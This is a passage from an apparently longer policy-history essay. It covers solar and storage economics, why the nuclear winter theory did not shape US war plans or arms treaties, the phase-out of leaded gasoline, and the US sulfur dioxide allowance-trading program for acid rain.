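Solar panels produce most of their power around midday. Once a region has many of them, electricity at noon can become almost worthless, while evening demand still needs other plants. Batteries now solve much of this problem. At good sites, electricity from solar farms with enough panels and batteries to meet a constant demand 95 percent of the time cost $54 to $82 per MWh in 2025, down from over $100 in 2020. Several days without wind are harder to cover, and many finished projects wait years for a grid connection. Financing is another obstacle in poorer countries, because nearly all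 of a solar farm's costs come before it sells any power. The yearly cost of capital, after inflation, is around 3 percent in the United States and more than 10 percent in the riskiest economies.

Other industries need different substitutes. Steelmakers use coal for heat and to pull oxygen out of iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job, but hydrogen made with clean electricity is still expensive. Battery weight is a problem for airlines, since jet fuel holds roughly forty times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium battery. Cleaner jet fuels exist but cost more than ordinary kerosene, and the 2025 law cut the maximum American credit for them from $1.75 to $1.00 a gallon.

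Even in electricity, most clean energy so far has met new demand. In 2025 clean generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) and total demand by 849, according to Argus Media, so fossil fuel generation fell by just 0.2 percent. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that Ember considers this the first fall caused by a lasting shift to clean power instead of an economic crisis or another one-off event.

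The usual energy statistics exaggerate how much clean energy the world still has to build. They count all the heat in coal, oil and gas, most of which goes to waste, but only the electricity from wind and solar, as Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new* explains. If a coal plant turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, one unit of solar electricity replaces three units of energy in coal.

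Closing a coal plant is harder than deciding not to build one. The owner has already paid for it, so a replacement has to cost less than the plant's fuel and upkeep alone. IRENA cites estimates that wind power with batteries now does in several large economies, including China and Germany. Owners may still keep a plant open as a backup, or because a government wants to protect the jobs. Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024, after the government had charged an extra tax on carbon for years and set a deadline for ending coal power.

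## Nuclear winter: why it did not enter war plans or arms control

According to the theory of nuclear winter, nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the burning wood, plastic, asphalt and oil would send up black soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. The land would cool, less rain would fall, and harvests could fail even in countries far from the war. Five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published this argument in *Science* in December 1983, and Sagan's magazine articles helped make it famous.

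If the nuclear winter findings were right, a country could ruin its own harvests by launching a nuclear attack, even if nobody fired back. American officials studied this possibility for several years, but nothing in the public record shows that they changed a war plan because of it.

### What the government's own scientists found

The government had its own research on nuclear winter and did not have to rely on Sagan's. In 1983 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in an internal study that a full-scale war could cut the sunlight reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. These figures come from a summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government papers declassified, reprinted by Portside (2024). In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons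 effects, gave a briefing on "atmospheric trauma" (National Security Archive, 2022). The Archive also notes that a 1988 interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

The Pentagon also paid the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review, which came out in December 1984. The committee declined to predict a specific temperature, but it found "a clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, including large temperature drops lasting weeks, unless several uncertain quantities were all near the mild end of their ranges or the scientists had overlooked something.

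Other advisers stressed how little anyone knew. A Pentagon science panel thought the evidence was as compatible with no long-term effect as with months of freezing weather. Two researchers working for the Pentagon went through 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and estimated 30 to nearly 300 times less smoke from wildfires than the *Science* paper had. Their estimate did not cover cities, which have more to burn and produce blacker smoke.

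### The Pentagon's answer

Congress ordered the secretary of defense to explain what nuclear winter meant for weapons, targeting, arms control and civil defense. Caspar Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that smoke could cool the earth by an unknown amount. He concluded that this possibility only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. The government was already trying to prevent it through deterrence, arms talks and research on missile defense, and he judged all three "fundamentally sound".

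He had some evidence that existing policy was reducing the danger. Over about twenty years, the number of American nuclear weapons had fallen by some 30 percent and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters, though this trend began long before anyone worried about soot. More accurate missiles can destroy a target with a smaller bomb, which also starts fewer fires.

Weinberger also wrote that the United States did not target civilian populations. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by congressional auditors, pointed out that this left an important question unanswered. Many military and industrial targets are in or near cities, and a bomb aimed at a rail yard would also burn the surrounding neighborhood.

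Congress was dissatisfied and told the Pentagon to write another report. The government spent $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in fiscal year 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986. Missile defense received about $2.7 billion in 1986, roughly 500 times as much. The officials who drafted the research plan had offered options of up to $14 million for 1986. Only $150,000 of the 1985 money was for target data and policy studies, and none of the officials' options would have increased that amount. The 1986 program also left out research on crops and ecosystems, so it could not show whether the cold would cause a famine.

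White House science officials wanted to settle the basic science before considering policy. One of them told GAO that policy assessments were four to six years away, and by then the Cold War was over.

### No place for smoke in the plans

An official who worked on plans for the Joint Chiefs of Staff told GAO that there was no new guidance and none was coming. Planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast when they assessed what a nuclear strike would do. This left out fires and the smoke they would produce, so planners would have had to change how they measured damage before they could consider nuclear winter.

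Consultants to the Defense Nuclear Agency had reported much the same in the summer of 1985. They found that detailed attack plans ignored how much smoke and dust each target and warhead would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Their study, Palomar Corp.'s *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis*, covered topics from targeting to civil defense, and several of its conclusions were awkward for the Pentagon. Moving people out of cities might not help them survive if they faced months of cold and darkness without enough food. A surprise attack on the enemy's leaders might become more tempting than an attack on its missiles, because it would use fewer warheads and produce less smoke.

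The Pentagon said that the consultants' study was not official policy, and nuclear winter does not appear to have entered policy since. The Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 do not base any decision on it. The targeting guidance is secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that smoke affects it.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gives the end of the Cold War as the main reason governments lost interest. A large nuclear war seemed much less likely after 1991, and researchers published almost nothing major on the subject between 1994 and 2006. This explains the later neglect well, but it can't explain why officials left their plans unchanged in 1985 and 1986, while the Cold War continued and Congress was holding hearings on nuclear winter.

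### The threshold proposal

Sagan wanted governments to reduce the world's arsenals until even a war that used every weapon could not cause a nuclear winter. He put this threshold at somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, when the United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 between them. The idea, which he called "elementary planetary hygiene", was appealing because it did not depend on wise leaders or reliable machines.

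Most of the scientists GAO consulted doubted that the threshold could be expressed as a number of warheads, because the effect on climate depends on how much soot the fires produce, which depends on what burns. A hundred bombs on city centers and oil refineries could produce more soot than a thousand on missile silos in open country. Scouras and his coauthors add that governments with fewer weapons would probably give up cities last as targets, since the threat to destroy them is the simplest deterrent. Large cuts in arsenals might then reduce the potential smoke only slightly. Countries might also replace many small bombs with fewer large ones.

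Planners objected to deep cuts mainly because they thought cuts could make war more likely. They believed that a large arsenal deterred attack because no enemy could hope to destroy enough of it to prevent retaliation. Cheating also matters more when arsenals are small. If each side has 25,000 warheads, hiding 200 more gives little advantage, but if each is limited to 500, it gives a 40 percent advantage. GAO also heard concerns that an attacker might stay just below a known threshold for nuclear winter, gambling that the victim would not retaliate for fear of crossing it.

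Nuclear winter could weaken deterrence even if no country reduced its arsenal. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using a limited number of nuclear weapons first. Palomar's consultants warned that this threat might lose credibility if a limited strike could cause a nuclear winter that endangered Americans at home. Others drew the opposite conclusion, that fear of nuclear winter would make everyone more careful. Scouras and colleagues reply persuasively that officials would advertise the danger if they believed this, but they do not, perhaps because an enemy might decide that the United States was too frightened to use its weapons.

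Both sides of the argument over missile defense could use nuclear winter to support their case. Weinberger claimed that even a simple defense might prevent more climate damage than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon, because warheads destroyed in flight start no fires. Critics replied that the Soviet Union would build more missiles to get through it. The consultants thought a defense could prevent a nuclear winter, or could help cause one if the country under attack also retaliated on a massive scale. They added that smoke might blind the defense's sensors.

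Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), found that throughout the debate hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited strikes, modern weapons and missile defense, while doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament. *Nuclear winter*, a 1984 paper from RAND, a think tank that advises the Pentagon, had predicted that politics might get in the way of sober thinking about policy. Some officials dismissed the subject because Sagan was already known as an opponent of nuclear weapons. That was a convenient reason but a poor one, because scientists at a weapons laboratory had reached similar results.

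Part of the difference from ozone depletion is that nuclear winter had no obvious remedy. Once people accepted that CFCs destroyed ozone, it was clear that the world should make less of them, and they argued about how much to cut and how soon. People who fully accepted nuclear winter could still disagree about whether fewer weapons would make the world safer.

Governments with nuclear weapons also saw no good substitute for them as a deterrent. Scouras and his coauthors think conventional weapons could provide some of that deterrence but not most of it. Smaller or earth-penetrating bombs offered a partial solution because governments could keep their arsenals and make less smoke, much as underground testing had let them keep testing with less fallout. Weinberger thought such weapons might help. But he warned that exploding bombs closer to the ground to limit fires could increase fallout,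 and he wanted better science before choosing.

### What the treaties limit

If nuclear winter had shaped arms control, the treaties should reflect it, as the wording of the 1963 test ban reflects concern about fallout. A treaty meant to reduce soot from a nuclear war would limit attacks on cities, the size of bombs, or the total number of weapons in the world.

None of the three main treaties that followed the 1983 paper was designed this way. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, a small part of either arsenal. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads each, or 3,100 for the two countries together, which is above Sagan's highest figure for the whole world. That treaty expired in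 February 2026. None of the three restricted which targets governments could choose.

American and Soviet negotiators wrote in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences" for everyone, eleven years before the *Science* paper. The preambles to the INF Treaty and START repeated those words, so the wording does not show that the paper influenced either treaty.

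The closest thing to a treaty based on nuclear winter is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. Its preamble mentions harm to the environment and to food security across national borders. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### Did it move Gorbachev and Reagan?

Some nuclear winter researchers believe that their findings helped end the arms race anyway, by changing the minds of the two men who could stop it. Their best evidence is a 2000 interview in which Mikhail Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He could easily have heard about the work from one of his science advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who led a committee of Soviet scientists who had studied the subject.

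Reagan took nuclear winter seriously too. In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, he recalled a volcanic eruption in the 1800s that brought snow in summer, and wondered what a whole nuclear war would do. But he used nuclear winter as an argument for missile defense, which became the biggest obstacle to an agreement with Gorbachev.

The order of events weakens the claim, at least on the American side. In November 1981, Reagan proposed eliminating the missiles later covered by the INF Treaty, and in May 1982 he proposed cutting warheads on long-range ballistic missiles by about a third. Both offers came more than a year before the *Science* paper, and the INF Treaty is close to the first of them. The Soviet Union's eventual acceptance still needs explaining.

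American officials saw no sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy. Weinberger thought Moscow was using it as propaganda and complained that Soviet scientists had run the worst-case numbers through an obsolete American climate model. His report is weak evidence about Gorbachev, who came to power the month it appeared. A year later, GAO could not reach a firm conclusion about what the Soviet government believed.

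Gorbachev had other strong reasons to want an agreement. The Soviet economy was struggling to pay for the arms race, and he needed better relations with the West to reform it. In April 1986 the reactor explosion at Chernobyl gave his government direct experience of a nuclear disaster. Most of the decline in the world's nuclear warheads, from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, came after the Soviet Union collapsed. When George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991, he was worried about who would control the Soviet ones.

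Scouras and his coauthors find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected the cuts. Gorbachev's statement still deserves some weight, though he made it more than a decade afterwards and had reason to present his choices as moral ones. Nuclear winter probably strengthened a wish for arms control he would have had anyway.

### How much soot, and how high?

Estimates of the cooling have changed a great deal since 1983. The figures below are from the review by Scouras and his coauthors. The first two are for land. The others are global averages, which are always smaller because the oceans cool slowly.

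| Study | War | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ***Science* paper, 1983** | United States and Soviet Union, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20°C after a month |
| **Improved models, early 1990s** | United States and Soviet Union | Land 10–20°C colder |
| **Robock and colleagues, 2007** | Smoke from a war of similar size | 7–8°C colder for years |
| **Mills and colleagues, 2014** | India and Pakistan | 1.1°C colder in the first year, 1.6°C after five years |
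| **Los Alamos, 2018** | India and Pakistan | Small changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |
| **Livermore, 2020** | India and Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than Mills found |

Michael Mills's team and scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disagree mainly about how much soot the fires would send high into the atmosphere. Both teams used the same climate model to study a war with 100 bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Mills's team assumed that 5 million tons of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated a fire instead and found that only about 0.2 million tons would reach the stratosphere. The rest would stay lower down, where rain would remove it.

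The result depends heavily on whether a firestorm forms. In a firestorm, separate fires merge, wind rushes in from all sides, and one column of hot air carries the smoke upward. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen, who had worked with Mills or on similar studies, objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was not typical of a crowded Indian or Pakistani city, which would have more to burn. The Livermore team then varied the amount of fuel and got smoke that rose higher than earlier studies had suggested, though its effects faded sooner than Mills's team had calculated.

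In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires rose from about 12 to 23 kilometers over two months because sunlight heated the soot and the air around it. This supports an important step in the theory of nuclear winter, in which sunlight lifts smoke high into the atmosphere. But in 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disturb the climate across much of Asia, and most of it stayed too low to do so. The cooling was mainly local. Neither case shows how smoke from a modern city would behave, since cities contain far more plastic than forests and burn differently from oil wells.

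The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) was a review that Congress requested in its defense law for 2021. The committee did no modeling of its own, so it did not settle the dispute between the laboratories. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about what would happen before and after the cooling. They lack good data on how much fuel modern cities contain, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out. They also do not know how farmers, markets and governments would react. These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next.

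The committee also found that many earlier studies had assumed wars much larger than today's arsenals allow. It proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The National Academies want several research groups to run the same cases through different models, as climate scientists routinely do, to find where the results diverge.

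In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later. France, Russia and Britain opposed it. The secretary-general appointed the members in July 2025, and they are due to report in 2027. An earlier UN expert report, *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988), appeared when the nuclear powers were already negotiating cuts, whereas the new panel will report after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons has expired.

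## Leaded gasoline and acid rain: two further tests

Leaded gasoline and acid rain each had an obvious remedy, which nuclear winter lacked. Refiners could leave the lead out of gasoline, and power plants could burn cleaner coal or remove sulfur from their smoke. The United States still took about fifty years to start phasing out leaded gasoline and ten to agree to cut sulfur emissions.

These delays help separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in the ozone case. Lead from car exhaust does its damage slowly and without obvious symptoms, so it produced no image like that of the ozone hole. The Ethyl Corporation existed to sell the lead additive, whereas DuPont could afford to give up CFCs. On acid rain, Congress faced opposition from coal companies and electric utilities, which later fought limits on carbon dioxide too. Because the United States dealt with both problems mainly through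 its own laws, treaty design cannot explain what happened there.

### The clearance of 1926

Engines knock when fuel ignites too early in the cylinder, which wastes power. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of gasoline prevented this. Other additives worked too, but treating a gallon with lead cost only about a cent. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive.

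That October, five men who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week. Some had hallucinated so violently that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline, and in May 1925 the US Public Health Service held a conference on it. The companies told the conference that they had no alternative, although Standard Oil was already selling a blend of gasoline and benzene. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) quotes memos in which GM and Standard Oil discussed several alternatives, including gasoline blended with alcohol or benzene.

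In January 1926, a committee of six medical experts reported "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline, based on a few months of tests on garage and filling-station workers. The experts warned that years of exposure might prove harmful and asked the government to keep investigating, but it did not. Within a few years, nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

For the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of the research. Its leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, even in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He argued that people excrete lead about as fast as they take it in, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80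 micrograms per deciliter of blood, far above what most people had.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, found the flaw in this argument while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth. Lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had built a clean enough laboratory, he could tell how much lead the environment had contained before industry. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. The levels Kehoe called natural were merely typical of people exposed to industrial lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but later measurements of Arctic ice supported Patterson.

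### Teeth, blood and gasoline

Patterson had shown that people carried too much lead, but not that it harmed them. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren near Boston, as the St. Louis survey had done to measure strontium, but he also tested for harm. In 1979 he reported that, after he allowed for differences between their families, children with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning.

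Because IQ scores follow a bell curve, a four-point loss across the whole population would raise the share of people scoring below 70 from about 2.3 percent to 4.2 percent, even though nobody would notice the loss in a single child. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but science advisers to the EPA dismissed the charge, and researchers elsewhere found similar effects. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* reports that later studies found no sign of a safe threshold. According to *Evolving from Reactive to Proactive Medicine*, American health officials cut the level at which they act on a child's blood lead from 60 micrograms in the 1960s to 5 in 2012. They have since cut it to 3.5.

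The industry also denied that the lead in people's blood came from gasoline. Joseph Annest and his colleagues answered in 1983 with blood samples from a national health survey. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead refiners used fell by about half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The parallel declines could have been a coincidence, but *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an EPA study by Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), describes stronger evidence. Blood lead rose every summer, when people drove more. In experiments, researchers changed the isotopes in gasoline lead to make it recognizable in blood. Both kinds of evidence suggested that gasoline supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s.

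### A rule about smog

Unleaded gasoline was on sale years before any of this research appeared. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut three other pollutants, including carbon monoxide, by 90 percent. GM responded with the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that uses platinum to break down pollutants. Lead ruins the platinum, so the EPA required filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline from July 1974, and new cars had fuel inlets too narrow for a leaded nozzle. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer earned anything from lead.

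The EPA issued a separate rule in December 1973 to protect health by reducing lead in the fuel for older cars. It gave much of the work to two young employees, Bridbord and Hanson, both in their first full-time jobs. They describe the opposition in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Many public health scientists thought old paint was the real danger to children. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. Opponents warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed.

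Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but lost in 1976 when the full appeals court ruled that the EPA could act on a risk without proving actual harm. Congress wrote that principle into the Clean Air Act the next year, in the same revision that added the ozone provision. The 2009 endangerment finding relied on similar wording.

Some accounts, such as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, credit the catalytic converter with removing lead from gasoline, whereas Bridbord and Hanson stress the health rule. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, cite an estimate that the health rule's limits on refineries account for about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, or over half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel. A law against smog therefore removed more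 of the lead than the rule based on evidence about lead, though that rule made the removal happen years sooner.

### The attempt to relax the rules

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits that was widely expected to weaken them. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that the EPA instead tightened them in October 1982. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control had made weaker limits harder to defend, and the refiners were divided. Under the existing rules a large refinery could use an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon, while the smallest could use up to 2.65. Large refiners had already paid for equipment that raised octane without lead, and several concluded that they would do better if the limits stayed and their small competitors lost their exemptions. The new rules phased out those exemptions.

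The EPA then studied whether to cut the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. Schwartz and his colleagues published these estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars:

| | 1986 |
|---|---|
| **Children's medical care and remedial teaching** | 600 |
| **Car maintenance and fuel savings** | 1,101 |
| **Less pollution other than lead** | 222 |
| **Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59** | 5,897 |
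| **Total benefits** | 7,821 |
| **Extra refining costs** | 608 |

The benefits of cutting lead in gasoline were about 13 times the costs. The EPA did not rely on the blood-pressure research because it was so new, but the ratio was still about 3 to 1 without it. Drivers alone would save more on spark plugs, exhaust pipes and fuel than refiners would spend. The estimate of the benefits to children was low because it left out lasting damage to their intelligence.

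The government had dropped its plan to relax the limits more than two years before this study, which is famous as a case of economics rescuing an environmental rule. The Center for Progressive Regulation, which is critical of cost-benefit analysis, says that the analysis played only a late, supporting role. Schwartz (1994) claims that it "neutralized the cost issue" and left people arguing about timing. The two views are compatible. The study best explains why the EPA cut lead so far and so fast, by over 90 percent with full effect in January 1986. The agency stopped short of a ban because some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves, between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon according to tests described in GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986).

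### Lead credits

To help small refineries, the 1982 rules let companies trade lead credits. A refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 1.1, could sell another refinery the right to use the 20 million grams it had saved. In 1985 refineries could also bank credits for later. They banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected, and used them in 1986 and 1987 while they installed new equipment. By mid-1987 they were trading over half of the lead they used. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

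The system was also easy to abuse. Because the limit was an average per gallon, anyone who diluted leaded gasoline with alcohol earned credits. About 600 such blenders, many of them large service stations, joined a market the EPA had designed for some 250 refineries. Some companies sold credits for gasoline they had never made. The EPA began auditing them and proposed over $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone.

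### The last countries to stop

Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from January 1996, by which time it made up less than 1 percent of sales. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell by 98 percent between the late 1970s and about 2000. (Limits on lead in paint and food cans also helped.)

No treaty required other countries to follow. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* explains that many governments delayed because officials were unsure what would replace lead and what it would cost. But lead falls mainly near the roads where cars emit it, so each country could get most of the benefit of acting without waiting for others. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000, and sub-Saharan Africa had largely stopped using it by 2006. Innospec, the last large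 maker of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, though small piston-engine aircraft still use it.

The history of leaded gasoline fits poorly with the theory that people act on harm they can see. The deaths of 1924 made front pages around the world and led to a few short-lived local bans, but the permanent rules were based on slight differences in test scores and blood samples that no parent would have noticed. The availability of substitutes doesn't explain the timing well either, because refiners knew other ways to raise octane in 1925 and no government made them switch. Even in the 1980s, replacing the lead cost less than 2 cents a gallon.

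Industry structure fits the leaded gasoline case better. The additive makers fought for as long as they could but lost once their allies had reasons to abandon them. GM needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, and large refiners opposed an exemption for small rivals. The policy also had bipartisan support. Richard Nixon's EPA began it, Ronald Reagan's strengthened it, and George H. W. Bush signed the ban.

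### Acid rain and the tall chimneys

The lead ban was a small part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which also dealt with acid rain. Coal contains sulfur, and burning it produces sulfur dioxide. In clouds, this gas reacts with water and other chemicals to form sulfuric acid. Nitrogen oxides form nitric acid in a similar way. Limestone can neutralize the acid, but thin soils over granite, like those in New York's Adirondack Mountains, cannot. Acidic water washes aluminum from the soil into lakes, where it damages fish gills.

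Earlier pollution rules had made acid rain worse. In the 1970s the government limited sulfur dioxide in the air around power plants, and utilities responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that these chimneys cleaned up the local air by sending the gas high enough to fall as acid tens or hundreds of miles away.

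Members of Congress proposed dozens of acid-rain bills in the 1980s, and none passed. The division was mainly regional. Power plants in states such as Ohio and Indiana burned high-sulfur coal, and much of the acid fell on New England, New York and Canada. Midwestern customers would have had to pay for cleaner lakes elsewhere. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, led the Senate's Democrats and kept bills from reaching a vote. John Dingell of Michigan, who resisted stricter rules for cars, did the same in the House as chairman of the committee in charge. Reagan wanted more research before acting. The government spent about $500 million on a ten-year study, which found that acid was harming some lakes and streams but that most forests were healthier than many people had feared.

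The obstacles fell away in 1989. Bush had promised during his campaign to cut sulfur emissions, and George Mitchell of Maine, who had been pushing acid-rain bills for years, replaced Byrd as Senate leader. In March 1990 Byrd tried to add compensation for coal miners who would lose their jobs and lost by a single vote. The Senate then passed its version of the law 89–11 and the House passed its own 401–21, with 87 percent of the Republicans in each chamber in favor. (In 2009, 4 percent of House Republicans voted for a climate bill that used the same method.)

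### How trading cut the cost

The law aimed to cut national sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. It covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000, which were together allowed to emit 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave plants free, tradable one-ton allowances, as the EU later did for carbon dioxide, and companies could save unused allowances for later.

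Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide and the law allows them a combined 12,000. Plant A can switch to cleaner coal and cut emissions for $200 a ton. Plant B would need scrubbers, which wash sulfur dioxide out of the smoke, at $800 a ton. If each has to cut 4,000 tons, the total cost is $4 million. If each instead gets 6,000 allowances and can trade them, A can cut 8,000 tons and sell B 4,000 allowances at, say, $500 each.

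| | Tons cut | Cost of cutting | Allowances | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, no trading** | 4,000 | $0.8 million | – | Pays $0.8 million |
| **B, no trading** | 4,000 | $3.2 million | – | Pays $3.2 million |
| **A, with trading** | 8,000 | $1.6 million | Sells for $2.0 million | Gains $0.4 million |
| **B, with trading** | 0 | $0 | Buys for $2.0 million | Pays $2.0 million |

Emissions are 12,000 tons either way, but with trading the cuts cost only $1.6 million, and each plant is $1.2 million better off. However, people near B still breathe all of its pollution. Few such "hot spots" developed in practice, though economists had worried about them.

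Free allowances were also useful politically. Because the total was fixed, Congress could give extra allowances to plants in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois without raising long-term emissions. Compliance was almost complete, since monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously and a plant without enough allowances had to pay $2,000 for each extra ton. The lead program had no comparable system and relied on companies' own reports.

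### Coal by rail

While Congress debated the law, government forecasts of its cost ranged from about $2 billion to $6 billion a year, and some industry forecasts were higher. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that it actually cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Both had promoted emissions trading, Schmalensee as one of Bush's economic advisers, but they do not attribute the lower cost entirely to trading.

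Buying low-sulfur coal was often the cheapest way to cut sulfur emissions. Wyoming and Montana have large deposits that are cheap to mine but far from most power plants. A federal commission set railroad freight rates until two laws, in 1976 and 1980, let railroads set their own, and the cost of shipping this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Utilities also found inexpensive ways to adapt their boilers to it. Emissions from the plants in the program were falling from 1985, a decade before the limits applied.

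Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions cuts to cheaper rail freight and two-thirds to the program. By the standard of Downs and his coauthors, about a third of the law's apparent depth was luck. The law still deserves credit for letting plants use the cheaper low-sulfur coal. Fuel switching produced 59 percent of the cuts in the first phase, and scrubbers produced 28 percent. If Congress had required scrubbers everywhere, as some lawmakers from high-sulfur coal states wanted, plants would have had to buy equipment that many did not need. Estimates of how much trading saved range from 15 to 90 percent, depending on which stricter rules it is compared with.

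Estimates of the benefits were even further off. In 1990 some economists expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, with over 95 percent of that unrelated to lakes or forests. The lakes have recovered slowly. But sulfur dioxide also forms fine particles that people inhale, and in the 1990s researchers found that these particles kill many more people than anyone had realized. Congress thus passed a very beneficial law based on a finding that described only a small part of the harm.

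### The market collapsed and the emissions kept falling

Congress had written the cap into the law and given the EPA no power to lower it as evidence on particles came in. In 2005 George W. Bush's EPA tried to lower it by requiring plants in many eastern states to hand in three allowances for each ton instead of one. The price of an allowance rose from $273 at the 2004 auction to more than $1,200, partly because hurricanes and damaged railroad tracks had disrupted fuel supplies. North Carolina and others sued. In July 2008 an appeals court ruled that the Clean Air Act required each state to stop harming its neighbors' air, which unlimited trading between states could not guarantee. Allowances fell from $315 to $115 that day. The EPA's replacement rule limited trading between states, and at the 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents.

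Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 5.1 million in 2010, and were below 1 million by 2023. State limits and federal rules on mercury forced plants to install scrubbers or close, and cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal. The policy of cutting sulfur therefore proved durable even though the trading system did not.

European countries used treaties to reduce sulfur emissions. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, about twenty of them promised a 30 percent cut from 1980 levels by 1993. All of them met the target, but Britain and Poland, two of the largest polluters, had refused to sign. The political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared members with nonmembers and found no sign that the protocol had reduced emissions, since most of the countries that joined were already planning to cut. A second protocol, signed in Oslo in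 1994, set a different target for each country based on how much acid the land downwind could absorb, and Britain accepted it. European sulfur emissions have fallen by more than 80 percent since 1990, though the end of communist heavy industry and the switch from coal to gas also contributed.

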